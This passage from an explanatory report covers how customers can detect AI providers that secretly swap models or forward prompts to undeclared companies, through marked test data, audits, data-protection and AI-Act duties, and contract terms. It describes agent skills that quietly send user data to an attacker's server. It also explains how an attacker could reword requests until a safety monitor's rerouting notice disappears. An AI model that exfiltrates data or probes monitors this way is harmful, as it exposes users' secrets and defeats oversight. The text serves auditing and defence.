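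Checks that only search code for patterns can flag data transfers that the user agreed to. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) counts 89 skills with scripts that send data to fixed outside addresses without the user's consent. But the example it prints sends alerts to an address taken from a configuration setting, so the user may well have chosen that address. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) describes a more careful method, which reports a risk only if private data can travel through the program to a point where it leaves.

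Some skills do useful work while sending data to an undeclared recipient. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes a stock-analysis skill that sends every matching request through the attacker's server. The user gets a normal report, while the attacker can read the share names, portfolio identifiers and login tokens. An unauthorised reseller can read prompts in a similar way, but here the call leaves from the customer's machine, and default-deny rules would block it if the attacker's server wasn't in the inventory.

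None of these studies measures how often ordinary, well-known applications make undeclared calls, but together they show that descriptions are unreliable often enough that customers have reason to check the traffic themselves. The studies cover software that researchers could read or run, but many MCP servers run on the operator's own computers. Pouryousef and colleagues found 332,130 addresses for such remote servers in November 2026, but only 101,363 accepted a connection without a login and listed their tools. Even when outsiders can call a tool, they can't see which other companies receive the request.

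### Can test data reveal a hidden backend?

To detect calls from a provider's servers, the customer can try marked test data, which contains something unique that she would recognise elsewhere. She might put an unused web address on her own server into a document and ask the system to summarise the document. Her server would record the time and network address of any visit. The request may also indicate the type of software that made it, because *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that coding agents make characteristic requests. She could also include a fake password and set an alarm for any attempt to log in with it.

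A visit to the marked address proves that someone or something read the document, but it doesn't prove wrongdoing, because the declared system may open links as part of its job and security software often checks them automatically. The customer should use a different address for each provider and find out first what a normal request triggers. The absence of a visit is even weaker evidence, because a company that forwards a prompt to another model has no need to open the links in it. This test could therefore easily have missed the forwarding alleged against Moonshot and DeepSeek.

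Marked data is much more effective if the suspected recipient agrees to search its records. The customer could put a different random name, such as an invented function name, into each of 59 coding requests. If the provider forwards 5 percent of requests at random, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one marked name reaches the recipient. A match would be almost impossible to explain by chance, and the customer could estimate the forwarding rate from the share of names that arrived. The names are impossible to guess, so the recipient could confirm them without revealing anything about its other customers.

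The provider could try to remove the marks, but changing a function's name may break the code that the customer asked about. The provider could more easily avoid detection by forwarding only some customers' requests, so the marked requests, like other audit traffic, should come from the customer's usual account and software.

A developer that suspects forwarding can run this test without anyone's help. Anthropic, for example, could buy access to Kimi, send it marked prompts and look for them in its own logs. Anthropic doesn't mention having done so. A match would strengthen its case by directly connecting a request made to Moonshot with one that arrived at Claude.

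### What could an on-site audit find?

An auditor with access to the provider's premises can look for the code that routes requests, the rules for outbound traffic, connection records, and accounts with or payments to other AI companies. This evidence does not depend on how closely the two models' answers resemble each other, so it could reveal copying that leaves the answers unchanged. It could have exposed what Xiaomi allegedly did with its customers' saved sessions.

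Undeclared calls may not noticeably increase a company's traffic. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 forwarded requests from Moonshot in ten days, or about one every three seconds. At 50 kilobytes each, they would total roughly 1.5 gigabytes a day, which is easy to overlook in the traffic of a large AI company. The requests allegedly travelled through a proxy service, so Moonshot's connection records could contain that service's address instead of Anthropic's. Stolen payment cards and false identities could keep the payments out of the company's accounts.

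An auditor should trace some requests from beginning to end. She can send a marked request as an ordinary customer, follow it through the provider's systems, and use her own equipment to record the traffic leaving the building. She should also check whether the declared model's servers processed the request. The provider could stop forwarding requests to an undeclared service while she is there, so unannounced visits and older records are more useful than a demonstration on an agreed date. Attested server software would make such a change harder to hide, provided the attestation covers the gateway that first receives the request.

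### Why the forwarding came to light at the receiving end

Customers of Moonshot's Kimi and of DeepSeek could see only their own connections to those companies. Any resemblance between the answers they received and Claude's would have been hard to interpret, because both companies had allegedly trained their models on Claude's output. Moonshot and DeepSeek had the relevant records but no reason to publish them.

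Anthropic, however, could read the requests after its servers had decrypted them. The requests contained clues to their origin, such as internal documents and working credentials from companies that had no obvious connection with the accounts. The saved sessions that Xiaomi allegedly replayed contained the names and contact details of hundreds of users, in at least a dozen languages. Anthropic says that it looks for irregular patterns in account data and tries to attribute whole groups of accounts to one organisation. It had a strong motive to investigate because it wanted to stop other companies from training on Claude's answers, and it found the exposed customer data during that investigation.

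Attributing requests to a company is difficult because several companies can use the same proxy service. Anthropic says that some of the accounts used by Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An investigator who attributed every request from those accounts to one company would get some of them wrong.

The receiving company may also have little to examine. Anthropic describes a platform for life-science researchers whose operators hid their users' requests by sending them through a service with zero data retention, meaning it doesn't store what customers send. Anthropic learned of the platform partly because the platform's developers also used Claude, through other accounts, to write their software. Anthropic could see code that sent a competitor's model requests that Claude would refuse, but only the competitor could see those requests arrive.

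Customers can't count on the company that receives their data to reveal an undeclared transfer. A company paid by the provider to process requests has no reason to look for a problem or report one, and a storage company may never read the data it receives. A company that does find forwarded requests decides what to publish and when, and the affected customers may learn only that someone's data was exposed.

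## What do laws and contracts oblige a provider to reveal?

The records that would settle most disputes about substitution or forwarding belong to the provider, and a customer can see them only if a law or a contract gives her access. Neither the EU's main laws on data and AI nor the new American state laws on AI audits require providers to tell customers which model answered each request. Some of these laws require providers to disclose who receives data or what a model is, and a careful contract can require them to disclose much of the remaining information.

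### Who received personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, such as names and medical details. It distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. A hospital that sends patients' letters to an AI service is usually the controller, and the service is its processor. If the service has another company handle the letters, that company is a sub-processor.

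Article 28 of the GDPR, reproduced in *Article 28 Processor* (2016), bars a processor from hiring another processor without the controller's written authorisation. If that authorisation is general, the processor must tell the controller about any addition or replacement in time for the controller to object. Britain has the same rule, in *Chapter IV Controller and processor*. According to European Commission guidance, the contract must also limit the processor to the controller's documented instructions.

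A service that secretly forwarded the hospital's letters to Claude would break the rule on authorisation, and if it saved the answers to train its own model, it would almost certainly break the hospital's instructions too. A dishonest provider could evade the notice requirement by leaving the recipient off the list. But Article 28 also requires the contract to let the controller, or an auditor it appoints, inspect the processor. This is the strongest legal right many business customers have to inspect a provider.

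Article 28 doesn't apply to source code that contains no personal data, and a provider that swaps in a cheaper model on its own machines has no new recipient to declare. The list also names companies, not models, so if it already includes Anthropic for one product, the hospital can't use it to tell which requests go to Anthropic. China's reported inquiry into Moonshot and DeepSeek is also about where data went rather than which model was used.

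A private user normally has no processor contract, because the service itself is the controller, but she can still ask who received her data. In a 2023 case about Austria's postal service, the EU's highest court ruled that a company must normally name the actual recipients when asked, and can't just describe them as "partners" or "suppliers".

### What the AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education or access to essential services, and some built into regulated products. An ordinary chatbot or coding tool usually isn't high-risk. The Act calls the company that sells a system under its own name the "provider", but the table uses "maker" to avoid confusion with the company serving the model.

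| Article | Who is responsible | What they must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 19 | Maker of a high-risk system | Build in automatic logs and keep those it controls for at least six months | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 25(4) | The maker and its suppliers | Agree in writing on information, technical access and other help | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 26 | Organisation using the system | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months, report risks and suspend use if necessary | December 2027 or August 2028 |
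| 53 | Developer of a general-purpose model | Document the model for authorities and for companies that build on it | August 2025 |

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law published on EUR-Lex in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Replacing the model in an older system could therefore bring it under the new rules, which gives its maker a reason not to disclose the change.

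The logging rules don't mention a model's identity or outbound calls. According to European Commission's *Article 12*, even the detailed list for remote biometric identification covers only the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. But logs must help to identify a "substantial modification", which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* defines as an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. A new model could easily be such a change, so a regulator could argue that the logs have to record it. Many logs probably will anyway, since *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* lists model versions and tool calls among the typical contents of current logs.

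A more serious problem is that the duty to keep logs may not cover the company that runs the model. Suppose an employer uses another company's software to rank job applicants, and a separate host runs the model. The software company must keep the logs it controls, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out, and the European Commission's *Article 26* gives the employer a similar duty. If the host substitutes a cheaper model, both sets of logs will contain whatever model name the host returned. The host's routing records would reveal the substitution, but neither article obliges the host to keep them, because it is only a supplier.

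The European Commission's *Article 25* offers a way to close this gap by requiring the software company and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs to comply with the Act. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) notes that this requirement covers any third party whose tools, services or models go into a high-risk system. The company could use the agreement to demand routing records and permission to test, but the article doesn't prescribe either. The Omnibus made breaches of the written-agreement requirement punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

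Article 53 applies to developers of general-purpose models, whether or not the models are used in high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists what developers must tell companies that build on a model, including its release date, architecture, number of parameters and licence. The list doesn't include numerical precision or anything about individual requests. A company can use the number of parameters to estimate how fast the declared model could generate text on known hardware. Most open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*. A reseller that only passes on someone else's model generally has no duty under this article.

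The Omnibus also gave the EU's AI Office powers over systems whose model and application come from the same company or group, with exceptions for areas such as border control and finance. Its officials can enter premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. They can order a company to preserve data or give access to its system, and they can bring in outside auditors. A company that refuses an inspection ordered by formal decision faces penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

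Such an inspection could uncover routing code that no customer would see. But the Office can use these powers only to enforce the AI Act, and it isn't clear that substitution in an ordinary chatbot breaks the Act. The Office also can't use the information it collects for any other purpose, so a customer who complained couldn't expect to receive the routing records for her own lawsuit and would have to rely on the published decision.

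### American law on deception and audits

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. It considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something material, meaning likely to affect their choice. It doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

A provider fits this description well if it charges for a large model and names it in every response but serves a small one. Serving a 4-bit copy is a harder case if the provider never stated the precision, because the result would depend on what reasonable customers expect. Section 5 prohibits misleading claims but doesn't create a general duty to identify the model, so a provider that makes only vague promises faces less legal risk.

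Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, and it can demand internal records during an investigation. A customer can sue for breach of contract or, in many cases, under state consumer law, and may then obtain routing records through the court. She first needs enough evidence to bring a credible claim, and a statistical test of the answers could help provide it.

Illinois passed the most demanding state rule on audits in 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which build the most capable models. They must publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The report includes the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). From 2028, large frontier developers must also hire an independent auditor every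 year. California and New York don't require annual independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The Illinois audit is unlikely to detect model substitution. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as a check on whether a developer meets the law's requirements for its safety framework, the document that explains how the developer manages catastrophic risks. A developer could follow its framework and still answer some requests with an older model that it had already reported.

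California doesn't require companies to hire independent verification organisations. SB 813, signed in September 2026, gives a state agency until January 2028 to develop criteria for designating these organisations, according to the text on GovBuddy. They can charge the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result. A court may consider an audit without treating it as conclusive. A companion law, AB 1405, will ban unregistered people from selling or conducting certain AI audits from January 2029, according to CalMatters. SB 813 defines such audits as checks, made for a third party, on the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If that definition also applies to AB 1405, customers who test an endpoint for themselves won't need to register.

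### Component lists

A provider can make its declarations in a standard format by publishing a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's components. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, and both now cover AI.

SPDX's AI profile can record a model's version, supplier, hash, type, training, known limitations and energy use. CycloneDX can attach a model card that describes the architecture, purpose and training data. It can also list outside services, with their network addresses and the direction in which data flows, which could give a customer a start on her inventory of permitted destinations. Many fields are optional in both formats, so a provider can produce a valid list that leaves out the details an auditor needs.

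Anyone who handles an unsigned list can change it, and the provider can later deny having issued it. A digital signature prevents both problems, but a provider can still sign a false list. Even an accurate list describes the system as built, while routing software may choose a different model for each request. The most useful entry is the hash of the weights, because a customer can compare it with the hash in a hardware attestation. A match is evidence that the machine loaded the listed model.

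### Does a right to change the service allow substitution?

Providers of online services commonly reserve the right to change or withdraw features. An AI provider may also define its product as a named service without promising a particular model. Such terms can allow the provider to point an alias at a newer version, as providers openly do, or to reroute requests for safety reasons, as OpenAI did with Codex.

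A contract clause that broadly allows a provider to change the model doesn't allow it to mislabel the model. If the provider replaced version 2 with version 3 but still put "version 2" in the response, the customer could reasonably say that it had misled her. The clause would make it harder for her to claim that the replacement itself broke the contract.

She should also check for terms that restrict automated requests, benchmarking or publishing test results. An audit might breach them, and the provider could then close her account.

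### Contract terms that make checks possible

A business customer with some bargaining power can ask for the following terms.

| Term | What it should specify | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | Dated snapshot, numerical precision and permitted settings | Comparison with a reference copy |
| Notice of rerouting | An error, or the substitute's name in the response | Automatic alerts whenever the model changes |
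| Permission to test | Number of audit requests, use of an outside auditor and right to share results | Audits without the risk of losing the account |
| Retained logs | Model, host and time for every request, kept for at least six months | Investigation of a failed test |
| Named recipients | Every company that receives prompts or answers, including gateways and subcontractors | Comparison with network records |
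| Remedy | Refund, right to leave and prompt notice of any exposed data | Compensation, and time to change passwords |

A reseller can keep these promises only if its own suppliers make similar ones, so the contract should require the reseller to pass the terms on to them. The provider should also regularly send the customer a hash of its log so that she can detect later changes to the entries. She could also ask for hardware attestation if the provider offers it.

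The contract must specify what happens after a failed test. If a customer runs a test every month with a 5 percent false positive rate, an honest provider has a 46 percent chance of failing at least once in a year. If the contract counts only failures that a second, independent test confirms, the chance falls to about 3 percent. These figures cover only random errors, and an undeclared system prompt could make an honest provider fail both tests. A confirmed failure should therefore oblige the provider to produce its routing records, and the remedy should depend on what they show.

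### What can a provider reasonably refuse?

Providers have good reasons to resist some of these terms. If a data centre fails, many customers would rather get an answer from another model than an error. A strict ban on rerouting would also force a provider to keep spare capacity for every pinned version, which would raise prices. A contract can let each customer choose between an error and a labelled substitute.

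Disclosure is more difficult when a provider reroutes a request to a weaker model because a safety monitor flagged it. An attacker who sees a notice learns which request triggered the monitor and can reword it until the notice disappears, so the provider might want to conceal the switch. But monitors also flag innocent users, who may then unknowingly rely on the weaker model's work. The provider can name the model that answered without explaining what triggered the switch. An attacker still learns something from this, though she might have noticed the change in quality anyway.

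A provider's routing records may contain other customers' prompts and trade secrets, such as how it divides work between models. The provider can give a customer the records of her own requests without revealing either. Checking whether those records are complete requires examining the wider system, which an independent auditor bound by confidentiality can do while reporting only the result. The Illinois law and the AI Office's new powers both provide for outside auditors, so this approach has precedent.

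Most individual developers and small companies have to accept a provider's standard terms. The AI Office may publish free template terms for contracts between makers of high-risk systems and their suppliers, and other buyers could copy them. But the terms would be voluntary, and Article 25 doesn't specify whether they should cover pinned versions or routing records.
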